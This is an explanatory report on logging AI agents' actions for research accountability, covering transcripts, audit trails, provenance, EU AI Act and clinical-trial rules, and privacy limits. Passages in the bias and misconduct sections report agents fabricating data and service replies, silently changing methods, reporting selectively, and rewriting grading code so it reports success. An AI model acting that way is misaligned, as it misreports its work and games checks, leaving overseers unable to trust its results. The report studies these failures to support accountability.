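# Logging what AI systems do, as a basis for accountability in research

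## What a record of AI actions is, and why research needs one

A record of AI actions is an account of what an AI system received, did and produced, in a form that someone else can check later. The most basic kind is a log, a time-ordered record that software writes automatically as events happen. Computer operators have long used logs to find faults. Researchers now also use AI systems to screen data, label text, run experiments and write papers, and they study how AI systems behave. Someone may later have to show what a system did, on whose instructions, and whether it acted with bias or broke the rules of research. Examining the system itself rarely answers these questions, because most of these systems use opaque models. Nobody can explain an opaque model's outputs by inspecting it, either because science does not yet understand how it works or because its owner withholds that information.

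### One run, step by step

Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. The model cannot open a file or query a database without a scaffold, the software around it that supplies its prompts, tools and stopping rules. When the model writes a request in a set format, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result as more text. A tool call is one such request to run a command, search, or read or change something outside the model. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many of these steps. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) find the same cycle of reasoning, acting and observing in simple coding assistants and in systems that write whole papers.

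A hypothetical hospital research team is recruiting for a heart-failure drug trial. It has 2,000 patient records and a list of entry criteria, including symptoms of heart failure and an acceptable kidney test from the past three months. The team rents a language model from a commercial vendor, connects it to the clinic notes and the laboratory database, and has it label each patient eligible, not eligible or unclear. A research nurse checks every "eligible" label before anyone approaches a patient. The principal investigator, the doctor who leads the trial, signs the final list.

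*The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) describes RECTIFIER, a language-model system that read clinical notes to screen patients for a heart-failure trial. It identified 92.3% of the eligible patients and correctly excluded 93.9% of the ineligible ones, compared with 90.1% and 83.6% for manual review. It cost about 11 cents per patient, against an estimated $34.75 for conventional screening. If 400 of the hypothetical hospital's 2,000 patients qualified, a system with RECTIFIER's accuracy would still miss about 31 of them and pass about 98 people who did not qualify. Nobody could tell from the accuracy figures alone which 31 patients were missed, or whether they had anything in common.

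The team needs the transcript for that. A transcript is the log of one run, and it contains the instructions, outputs, reasoning text, tool calls and their results. Reasoning text is the working that a model writes before its answer, and it does not always accurately show how the model reached that answer. The transcript and the nurse's check for one patient in the hypothetical trial might look like this.

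| Part of the run | Source of the entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Research team | The trial's criteria and the instruction to label this patient |
| Inputs | Scaffold | The available tools, a limit of 20 steps, the model's version |
| Step 1 | Model | Reasoning text on what to check first, then a tool call for the past year's clinic notes |
| Step 1 | Notes system | Eleven notes, two of which mention breathlessness |
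| Step 2 | Model | A tool call for kidney results from the past three months |
| Step 2 | Laboratory database | An error message: the request timed out |
| Step 3 | Model | Reasoning text that adopts a kidney value from a letter eight months old |
| Output | Model | The label "eligible", with a one-sentence reason |
| Grading | Nurse | Agreement with the label |

The last two rows show a label and a nurse's agreement with it, but not that the agent had earlier hit a database error and dropped the three-month rule without saying so.

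The division into inputs, loop, output and grading follows Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* calls it a sandwich. Real runs are harder to lay out than the table suggests, because some have thousands of steps or several agents working at once. Even the inputs can be hard to recover, since the researcher may have written only part of what the model reads, and the rest may come from the vendor and the scaffold. Grading belongs in the log too, because graders make mistakes. The grader may be a person, a set of automatic tests or another language model, and a later reader needs to know what material and criteria it had.

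### Logs, audit trails, provenance and model cards

A transcript covers only the run itself. An audit trail links logs to the human decisions around them, including approvals, changes and exceptions. It would record the meeting at which the hospital approved the model, and the reason someone reworded the instructions after the first 900 patients. It also protects the whole record so that alterations can be detected. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that such decisions deserve the same standing as technical data. They observe that in many organisations, approvals sit in email threads while the technical history sits in experiment trackers and configuration files, and nobody can match the two chronologically.

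Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a particular dataset, file, result or claim. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) showed why it matters in *Beyond fabrication*, where they re-examined papers that nine AI agents had written on fifteen open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers had passed the benchmark's integrity check, although the exact count depends on the judge, since a second judge passed twice as many in a sample of 30. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced individual numbers by hand, they found that about four in five of the unsupported ones did exist in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run, although commentators tended to call the papers' failures fabrication. A check that only looks for a number somewhere in the files accepts 87 to 95% of these misattributed numbers. To catch them, a checker needs to know which run produced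 each number, and only provenance shows that. Traceability is the wider ability to follow a result back to the data, model, settings, actions and people that produced it.

These records differ from the documents that developers publish about their systems. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits, and a datasheet does something similar for a dataset. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish records *from* a system, which concern how it ran, from records *about* it, which concern how people commissioned, built and monitored it. Model cards belong to the second group. They are also static, and Ojewale and colleagues call them snapshots. The hypothetical hospital should read the vendor's model card before it starts, but the card cannot contain the timed-out laboratory search, which happened months after the card was published.

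### AI as the instrument and AI as the thing studied

In a hospital drug trial, an AI model may help choose which patients enter. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* that much of the existing guidance does not cover this use, because reporting guidelines for AI in medicine mostly address studies that test the AI itself. A screening tool can affect who joins a trial without being listed in the protocol as something to evaluate, and an inspector may then have no way to reconstruct its decisions. Wójcik and colleagues also find that eligibility screening has the strongest evidence of any AI use in trial operations, though most of this evidence comes from past data or simulated screening and little from live trials.

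One study has directly measured how much a record adds when AI does the research. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. They then had a language model look for methodological faults in the results. When the model saw only the finished paper, it judged correctly 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, a large gain that still left about a quarter of its judgements wrong.

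When researchers study AI itself, the record of its actions is their raw data. They commonly measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers, and report the share of tasks that an agent passes. Kirgis and colleagues read the transcripts behind one such benchmark, τ-Bench Airline, in which agents act as an airline's customer-service staff. They found that half of its 50 tasks were faulty, with ambiguous instructions, errors in the database or grading, or reference answers that contradicted the airline's own policy. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that 13 agents passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the published score had partly reflected errors in the benchmark.

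Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not remove the need to read transcripts, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut. They also argue that how an agent succeeds matters, because a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere. An agent that copies a software fix from the project's later history passes the test but will have nothing to copy on a new problem. This seems right wherever people use a score as a forecast, which is nearly always. The argument is weaker against the objection that reading long transcripts at scale means relying on other language models, which make errors of their own. Kirgis and colleagues accept that these models are imperfect and ask researchers to check their output against human labels.

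### What "biased" and "unethical" mean here

Bias has two senses in this field. One is unequal treatment of groups. Young (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, gave language models emergency-department cases and changed only the patient's gender or name. The urgency ratings shifted. In DeepSeek-V3.1, changing the stated gender alone shifted them in one direction, while in Gemini-3-Flash the one-sided shift appeared only when name and gender changed together. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews audits in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. In the hypothetical trial, bias of this kind could mean that the 31 missed patients were mostly women.

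The other sense is a skewed choice of evidence. Luo and colleagues tested two research systems, and both used the final test scores to choose which experiments to report, favouring those with high scores even where the training or validation results were weak. The published result then makes the method look better than it is, although no patient is treated unequally.

"Unethical" describes conduct that would break the rules of research if a person did it, whether or not a model has intentions. Fabrication is the clearest example. Yang and colleagues built 33 tasks that an agent could not honestly complete, and ran seven models from early 2026 on each. In one task, the data file contained column headings but no data. An agent running Claude 4.6 Sonnet still reported loading 2,400 rows, gave vibration and temperature statistics for four machines that did not exist, and issued a maintenance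 schedule. Human annotators found outright misconduct in 15.6% of the 231 runs, or 34.2% when they included work that was unsound but not dishonest. Because the tasks were designed so that agents could not complete them honestly, these rates don't estimate how often agents fabricate in ordinary work.

Hidden changes to method are less dramatic and perhaps harder to notice. The systems in Luo and colleagues' tests sometimes used only part of the dataset they were given, or made up a substitute, and did not report this in the paper. The eight-month-old kidney value in the hypothetical transcript is a small example of the same fault. Unauthorised acts go beyond what the instructions or permissions allow. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which agents rewrote the code that graded them so that it reported success.

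Some of these agents also leave false evidence. In another of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to use an outside service but had no access key. The agent, running Qwen3.5, fabricated the service's reply, including a message number and usage statistics, and then analysed it. This is why it matters that software other than the model writes the log. A scaffold that recorded outgoing requests would have shown no successful request matching that reply.

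### From the flight recorder to accountability

The proposal that autonomous machines should carry a record for investigators came from robotics, before today's agents existed. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka called for robots to have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, continuously storing sensor readings and internal status. They argued that without one, investigators could not discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and the public would be unlikely to trust such machines. By 2022, the ethical black box project had tested recorders on small robots and drafted a common standard, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

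Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) calls for records of how a system worked, like those from a flight recorder, and of how and why people created it. It also calls for linking both to the aims of whoever governs the system. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* similarly asks those who develop or run AI systems to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that they can analyse outputs and answer inquiries.

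Both proposals treat the record as a means to accountability. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that this word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and gave it a narrow meaning. He was writing about European public bodies, but Chappidi and colleagues, among others, now apply his definition to AI. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Each of these parts depends on a record in a different way.

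The actor is a person or an organisation, never the model. Finding the right one is difficult because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In the hypothetical trial, the vendor trained the model, the team wrote the instructions, the nurse agreed with the label and the investigator signed. Responsibility can depend on details as small as the wording of a prompt. When Yang and colleagues removed wording that pressed the agents to finish their task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, although the agents made up data just as often and only disclosed it more. The author of a prompt therefore bears some responsibility, and so does the developer of the model. Without a record of the exact prompt and the model version, nobody can divide the blame between them.

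The forum might be an ethics committee, a regulator, a journal or the patients. Each asks different questions, and none of them saw the AI system act. An inspector may want to know who approved the model, while a patient may want to know why the trial turned them away. The record has to be complete enough for the inspector and clear enough for the patient to understand.

Accountability concerns what a system has already done, and a language model cannot be relied on to repeat its work on request. In one study from the pain-management paper's review, four commercial models answered nine medical questions five times each, and the answers varied between repetitions. If the hospital asked its model today why it had labelled a patient eligible in March, it would get new text written after the event.

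Finally, consequences have to fall on the right people in the right measure. Bovens considers it morally soundest to judge each person by their own contribution, which also requires the most detailed record. For example, the responsibility of the nurse who agreed with a wrong label depends partly on whether her screen showed the date of the kidney test.

A record does not create any of these relationships. If the hospital published all 2,000 transcripts but no body had the duty to read them and the power to act, it would be transparent but not accountable, a distinction Bovens insists on. A trace also does not justify what it connects. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) notes that standards define traceability as relationships between things, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it, and that the traced record contains no judgment of whether a step was warranted. The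 hypothetical transcript links an old kidney value to the label "eligible", but the forum has to decide whether a careful doctor could have accepted that value.

Keeping the record also affects the people involved. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that some employees resisted the record-keeping that accountability rules had added to their work. The hospital's log would hold extracts from patients' notes and show how many seconds the nurse spent on each label.

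## Which records the rules require, and which they restrict

Few rules require a full transcript. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs from some AI systems, but it exempts systems built only for research, and its logging requirements do not take effect until December 2027. Clinical-trial rules require audit trails, though regulators wrote them with human data entry in mind. Journals mostly ask authors to disclose their use of AI. Data protection law limits how much of a patient's record a log may hold, and for how long.

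### Logging under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is part of a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device. The Act also distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

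The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records serve three purposes: spotting risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. Their logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, Article 12 leaves open whether the log should include instructions, reasoning text or tool calls.

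Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. The limit to logs "under their control" matters when a hospital rents a model, because the hospital's scaffold may hold the tool calls while the vendor's servers hold the rest, and neither article requires anyone to combine them.

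The software vendor Flux Point Studios points out that providers must keep their technical documentation much longer, for ten years under Article 18. An inspector who arrived in the fifth year could therefore read how the provider had designed the system but might find no record of any particular run.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendments did not change the logging articles. High-risk systems already in use by those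 dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore install a hiring tool in November 2027 and run it for years with no logging duty under the Act, as long as the tool's design did not change significantly.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order a company to retain the data and documents needed to check compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms. Such an order cannot recover a log already deleted after the six months ran out.

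### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason for the postponement. By October 2026 they had published one standard for the Act, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

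Two of the drafts concern logging. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation, and that the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and ties it to the Act. In June 2026 the international text was a final draft and the European text had just gone out for comment. The catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, which would give providers about six months before the first duties begin.

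The European draft would fill some of the gaps. It counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event, so the missing kidney result in the hypothetical hospital trial could itself be an event to log. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it, which could take far longer than six months. However, the draft limits traceability under Article 12 to showing whether the system ran as the version on the market and within its intended purpose, and a system can meet both conditions and still mislabel a patient.

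ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, groups the triggers for logging into ordinary operation, automated monitoring (including detection of unwanted bias) and human oversight. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and logging adds cost and can slow the system down.

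Under the same draft, logs would describe errors in detail. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, lists the failed operation, any retries, the fallback and the recovery steps. In the hypothetical run, such entries would show that the laboratory database timed out. They might not show that the model then took a value from an old letter, because that step took place in its reasoning text, outside the software's error-handling code.

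### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models from the Act if they were developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Omnibus did not change this exemption. Article 2(8) separately exempts research and testing on a system before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on why someone built the system, regardless of whether the user is a scientist. An agent that a biology laboratory wrote to run its own experiments falls outside the Act. A general commercial model does not become exempt when a university rents it, but most research uses of such a model, like labelling text or writing papers, are not on the high-risk list and so carry no logging duty. The exemption makes the most difference for a research tool whose use would otherwise be high-risk. A hypothetical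 example is a system that a university builds for a study of admissions and that decides which real applicants get a place, affecting them just as a commercial product would.

The case for the exemption is that it protects scientific freedom and that research already has its own controls. Under the Act's preamble, exempt research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards. The argument is reasonable if those standards require a usable record. The standards for clinical trials partly do, but those in most other fields require much less.

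The hypothetical hospital could argue that its scaffold and instructions form a system made only for this trial, although the vendor's model is clearly not research-only. Even if that argument failed, the tool would be high-risk only if it fell under Annex III or were a medical device that needs outside assessment. Matching patients to a trial does not obviously fit either category. The principal investigator should therefore not rely on the AI Act to require anyone to keep the transcripts.

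### Audit trails in clinical trials

The main US rule is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997. It covers electronic records that FDA regulations require. Organisations that keep such records must have secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that show when operators create, modify or delete them. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and organisations must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record it belongs to.

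The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), goes further by calling for systems that preserve the first entry and every later change, with the reason for the change where appropriate. It also covers logs of user accounts and permissions, and of workflow actions beyond data entry, and it calls for the audit trail to stay switched on. Regulators and industry agreed the current version in January 2025, and it has applied in the EU since July 2025.

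These rules protect data from the moment they enter the trial's records, but they are weaker on how an AI system arrived at an entry. If the scaffold in the hypothetical trial wrote the label "eligible" into the trial database through the nurse's account, the audit trail would show her name, the time and the label. The account would be correct, but readers could wrongly conclude that the nurse made the judgement. A separate account for the agent would fix this easily and would fit the guideline's provisions on who holds which permissions. The failed laboratory search would still be missing unless the hospital also kept the transcript.

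The rules leave a larger gap for patients who never enter the trial. The FDA requires investigators to keep case histories for people who receive the drug or serve as controls. An earlier version of the ICH guideline included a log of everyone screened in its list of essential trial documents, but such a log usually has one line per person with an outcome. For the roughly 31 eligible patients whom the hypothetical system would miss, that line might contain only the word "ineligible" as the outcome.

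Retention periods for clinical trial records are much longer than under the AI Act. US investigators generally keep their records for two years after the FDA approves the drug or, without approval, two years after the study stops. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires the trial master file, which holds the essential documents about a trial, to be kept for at least 25 years after the trial ends. The file must let an inspector verify how the investigators conducted the trial. If a model sorted the candidates, there is a good case for including its transcripts, though the regulation does not mention them.

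### Guidelines and journal rules

Outside clinical trials, researchers mostly face disclosure rules. The European Commission's living guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in 2024, recommend that researchers name the tools they used substantially, with details such as version and date, and explain how the tools affected the work. They also recommend making prompts and outputs available where relevant. The guidelines are not binding, and researchers decide for themselves what is relevant.

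Medical journals that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors expect authors to disclose AI use at submission and describe it in the paper. Among machine-learning conferences, ICLR 2026 required authors to report any use of a language model, whereas NeurIPS 2025 asked for a declaration only if the model was an important, original or unusual part of the method. None of these rules requires every author to keep a transcript, so even an honest disclosure may give a reviewer no way to find a missing result or a dropped criterion. Some researchers have proposed that journals demand the logs themselves.

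The publisher Frontiers goes further in its guidance, *Stay traceable*, which recommends that researchers keep auditable records of all AI use, including prompts, model names, versions and dates, and be prepared to share them. But it also supplies prompts that ask the model to write the log entry at the end of a session, which produces a summary after the event rather than a log. The guidance warns that models lose track of earlier instructions in long conversations, so the summary would be least reliable for the longest sessions. Researchers can use these prompts to draft a disclosure, but they should also export the conversation from the software.

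| Rule | What it demands | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | A log, for high-risk systems only | Provider and deployer | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation | Provider | Ten years |
| US 21 CFR Part 11 | An audit trail | Whoever keeps the electronic record | As long as the record |
| ICH E6(R3) | An audit trail | Sponsor and investigator | Set by national or EU law |
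| European living guidelines | A statement, with prompts and outputs where relevant | Researcher | None |
| *Stay traceable* | A log of AI use, as advice | Researcher | None |
| Medical journal editors' recommendations | A statement | Author | None |

### What privacy law restricts

Transcripts can contain a great deal of personal information. In the hypothetical trial, one patient's transcript includes the text of eleven clinic notes, most of them irrelevant to heart failure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need, and to keep it in identifiable form only for as long as they need to. It also requires them to be able to show that they comply, which is a reason to keep records. The hospital therefore has to justify each part of the log by a purpose more specific than the chance that it might be useful one day.

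If safeguards are in place, the GDPR lets researchers store data for longer than others may, and refuse an erasure request that would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. But a log kept to investigate the researchers' own conduct may not count as research data. A hospital that wants to keep transcripts for years would therefore do better to name accountability as a purpose from the beginning and state the retention period in its protocol.

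Most of the patients whose 2,000 records the hypothetical agent reads never see a consent form, because screening comes before consent. In the United States, the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research, lets an ethics board approve the use of identifiable records for screening without consent. European hospitals need a legal basis under the GDPR and national law. If patients join and later withdraw, the Clinical Trials Regulation lets investigators keep using data they obtained under the earlier consent. Patients who were only screened gave no such consent, so the hospital has the weakest grounds for keeping their transcripts.

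People can also ask to see what a log holds about them. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data. He had a right to the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights and those rights outweighed the employees' own. A patient in the hypothetical trial might therefore learn that the agent had opened her notes in March to screen her, but not which nurse checked the label.

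Testing for bias creates another conflict, because it needs the sensitive data that privacy law protects most. The Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which permits the use of special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission applies only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. Other parties must not receive or gain access to the data, and the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Read strictly, these conditions let a hospital find and correct a bias but prevent an outside auditor from repeating the test on the same data. A patient's sex is not special category data, but the clinic notes are, because they are health data. If the research exemption takes the hospital's tool outside the AI Act, Article 4a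 does not apply, and the hospital must rely on the GDPR alone.

Confidentiality also affects where transcripts are stored. Every tool call that returns a clinic note may send that note to the vendor's servers, so the hospital needs a contract that limits what the vendor does with it. The vendor may delete its copy on its own schedule, so a hospital that expects to need the record has to save its own copy.

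### The price of each compromise

Flux Point Studios suggests reading Article 12 cautiously, logging only what its three stated purposes require and replacing names with codes where possible. This lowers the privacy risk. But those purposes concern the safety and monitoring of a product, and an investigation into research misconduct may need the details that this approach leaves out.

Redaction, the removal of identifying details, can also destroy evidence. The simplest US method of de-identifying health records removes every part of a date except the year. Suppose the agent screened a patient in March 2026 using a kidney value from July 2025. After redaction, that value would be dated "2025", and so would an acceptable one from late December, so nobody could tell that the agent had broken the three-month rule. Moving all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days would preserve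 the gaps between them, but US rules would then require an expert to confirm that the risk of identification was very small. ICH E6(R3) accepts changes to an audit trail in rare cases, for example if personal information got into it by accident, but only with a record of the change and the reason.

A hospital can instead replace each patient's name in the transcript with a code and keep the list linking codes to names in a separate, locked file. This preserves the dates and the order of events, and an investigator with permission can still go back to the original clinic note. If someone destroys the linking file early, the transcripts will still show what the agent reported reading, but nobody will be able to check them against the patient's chart. If only the locked file records sex, age and ethnic group, a reader of the coded transcripts cannot see whether the missed patients were mostly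 women. Free text can also identify a patient even without their name, for instance through a rare diagnosis and the name of a village.

Tiered access gives different readers different versions of the record. An inspector might see everything, while the ethics committee sees coded transcripts and the public sees only counts and the wording of the instructions. This is probably the least damaging compromise, since the full record survives, but it makes outsiders depend on insiders. A journal reviewer who receives 20 redacted transcripts cannot know whether the hospital chose the 20 best ones, and an application for fuller access may take months.

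Fixed deletion dates are easy to administer and easy for patients to understand, but records may be deleted before anyone complains. US rules on misconduct in federally funded health research generally allow allegations up to six years after the event. A hospital that deleted its March 2026 transcripts after six months would have no transcripts to examine for most of that period. A deletion rule therefore needs a date late enough to give people time to complain, and a way to suspend deletion once someone does.

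### A retention plan for the hypothetical trial

Under these rules, the hypothetical hospital could handle enrolled patients' records differently from everyone else's. For enrolled patients, it could put the coded transcripts, the nurse's checks and the exact instructions in the trial master file and keep them for the 25 years that EU law requires. It would also have to keep the linking file that long, because an inspector may have to compare an entry with the patient's chart.

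It is harder to decide whether to keep transcripts for patients the system did not label "eligible". With the accuracy assumed earlier, there would be about 1,530 of them among the 2,000 patients, including the 31 whom the system wrongly turned away. The privacy case for deletion is strongest for these transcripts, but they are also the only ones that could show whether the system wrongly excluded people. The hospital could keep a random sample, but a sample of 300 would contain only about six of the missed patients, too few to show whether women were missed more often than men.

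It would be better to keep all 1,530 records in coded form, with sex and age band attached, until someone has tested them for bias, and to set a fixed date for review. After the test, the hospital could delete the clinic notes inside the transcripts and keep the labels, the reasons and the dates of the results used. This smaller record would still show that the agent had used an eight-month-old kidney value, but not that it had overlooked a mention of breathlessness in a clinic note. If the ethics committee considers that kind of error likely, it has grounds to approve keeping the notes longer too, perhaps for the six years in which an allegation could still arise.

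## Choosing what to record

No binding rule lists everything a research log must contain, so the team that builds the system has to choose. The logs the software already writes are the easiest to keep, but developers design them to find software faults, and an ethics committee or a patient will want other facts. It is safer to write down the questions a future critic would ask, then identify the events and fields needed to answer them.

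### Working back from the questions

*PrIMe* (Munroe, Miles and colleagues, 2006) describes a procedure for choosing what to record in ordinary software. The developers ask users what they will want to know about the origin of a result. For each question, they list the pieces of information that make up the answer, including the links between them, because a blood test is useless if nobody can tell which donor it belongs to. They then map the people and programs in the system, find out which of them has each piece, and change the system if none does.

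One example is a system for screening donor organs, which connected a hospital, a health records service and a testing laboratory. The developers wanted to be able to find out how many doctors had worked on a case. The messages between the three organisations contained donor numbers, test requests and results, but nothing about individual doctors. The developers found the answer only after dividing "the hospital" into the doctor, the screen where doctors log in, and the program that collects donor data. If only a person knows something, the system needs a form where that person can enter it.

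For the hypothetical heart-failure trial, the list might begin like this.

| Question | Who might ask | Information needed | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the trial turn me away? | A patient | The label, and the document that decided each criterion | Scaffold |
| Did every patient face the approved criteria? | Ethics committee | The exact instructions in each run, and the approval of each version | Scaffold and committee minutes |
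| Could the nurse have noticed the old kidney test? | Inspector | What her screen displayed, and for how long | The nurse's review screen |
| Did the system miss women more often than men? | Statistician | Labels for all 2,000 patients, with sex and age band | Scaffold and patient register |
| How many versions of the instructions did the team try out? | Journal reviewer | Every version and its results, including the rejected ones | The team's own notes |

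A log from the scaffold alone would leave the last question and the inspector's unanswered. The nurse's screen is a separate program that has to log its own events, and the rejected instructions may exist only in someone's memory. The method also depends on who writes the list. A team is unlikely to think of the questions that would embarrass it, so it should ask a statistician or a patient representative from outside the trial to add some.

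### Approvals and waivers beside technical events

Several of these questions concern decisions that people made before the agent opened any patient's notes. Ojewale and colleagues built their audit-trail framework to cover such decisions. They started from two invented incidents. In one, a bank's chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage, and in the other, a note-writing assistant may have contributed to delays in following up abnormal test results. They then worked out what investigators would need in each case, including the version running at the time, the prompt templates, the approvals, and how often clinicians had accepted the assistant's drafts almost unedited.

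The framework follows a model from training through selection, adaptation, testing and deployment to everyday operation. A hospital that rents its model has no access to the training stage, so its records start at selection, with the model's name and release, the licence restrictions, the intended and excluded uses, and the project's owner. During adaptation, the hospital versions its prompts and tool definitions, so rewording the instructions after 900 patients creates a new version with an author and a date. During operation, it adds routine checks, complaints and incidents, along with what staff did about them.

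The same log records human decisions as three types of event. An approval authorises something, a risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control, and an attestation is a formal statement, for example that the team has the right to use a dataset. Each records who made the decision, why, what it applies to, any conditions and the supporting documents. The waiver is perhaps the most valuable. In the hypothetical trial, the nurse checks only the "eligible" labels, so nobody reviews the rejected patients, including the 31 who were wrongly rejected. That may be a sensible use of her time, but without a waiver in the log, an investigator could not tell whether anyone had decided to leave those patients unchecked.

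Every event has the same twelve core fields: an event number, time, system, actor, event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form field for details, two hashes that reveal tampering, and an optional signature. Individual sectors can add rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment. One layer of software, made up of emitters, captures the events, a second stores them so that nobody can change them undetected, and a third lets auditors search them. An auditor can reconstruct the history of one deployment or compare two versions, and the system can also log the auditor's access.

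Ojewale and colleagues wrote an open-source Python library that implements part of this design. Developers can attach it to a training script with a few lines of code. The team has not tested whether investigators reach better conclusions with it. They advise organisations to prefer metadata to raw text to protect privacy. By default, the library's component for live use stores a fingerprint of each request and response, the response time and at most a short preview, which is too little for research. With such a record, the hospital could prove that the agent had processed a patient at 10:42 under version 1 of the instructions, but not that it had relied on an old kidney test.

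### Why a complete list of actions is not enough

A log that contains every word can still be hard to use. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) separates visibility from auditability, because a log can show everything that happened without showing which events matter for a particular conclusion. Reviewers usually start from a claim rather than the top of the log, and ask which file supports it, what produced that file and whether anyone checked it.

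*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers on its own. The system was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while maintaining accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, yet its paper presented this as improved training efficiency. The logs contained the code and the measurements, but nothing linked the efficiency claim to the figures for computation and time, and independent evaluators spent hours tracing the contradiction by hand.

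### Entities, activities and agents

Most proposals for adding such links build on PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing where things come from. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) defines three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a chart. An activity is a process that uses entities and produces new ones. An agent is anyone or anything with some responsibility for an activity, so in PROV the word covers people and organisations as well as software.

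In the primer's example, a blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The provenance record shows one activity that combined a government dataset with a list of regions, and another that drew the chart from the result. It links both activities to Derek, who acted on behalf of a company called Chart Generators Inc. Betty can see that the error could be in the data, in how it was combined with the regions, or in how the chart was drawn, and she knows whom to ask.

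The hypothetical hospital could describe its screening in the same terms. The label "eligible" is an entity, and the activity that produced it used a letter and the trial's criteria. The screening software is an agent that acted on behalf of the research team. Recording that relation matters for accountability because it links the software to people who can explain what they did.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with AI agents, tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses. These are recorded in the same graph as the data and ordinary computing tasks, whereas agent software usually logs them separately. The shared graph should let a researcher find the data behind a decision, how the decision affected the workflow, which outputs it affected, and where an error entered and how it spread.

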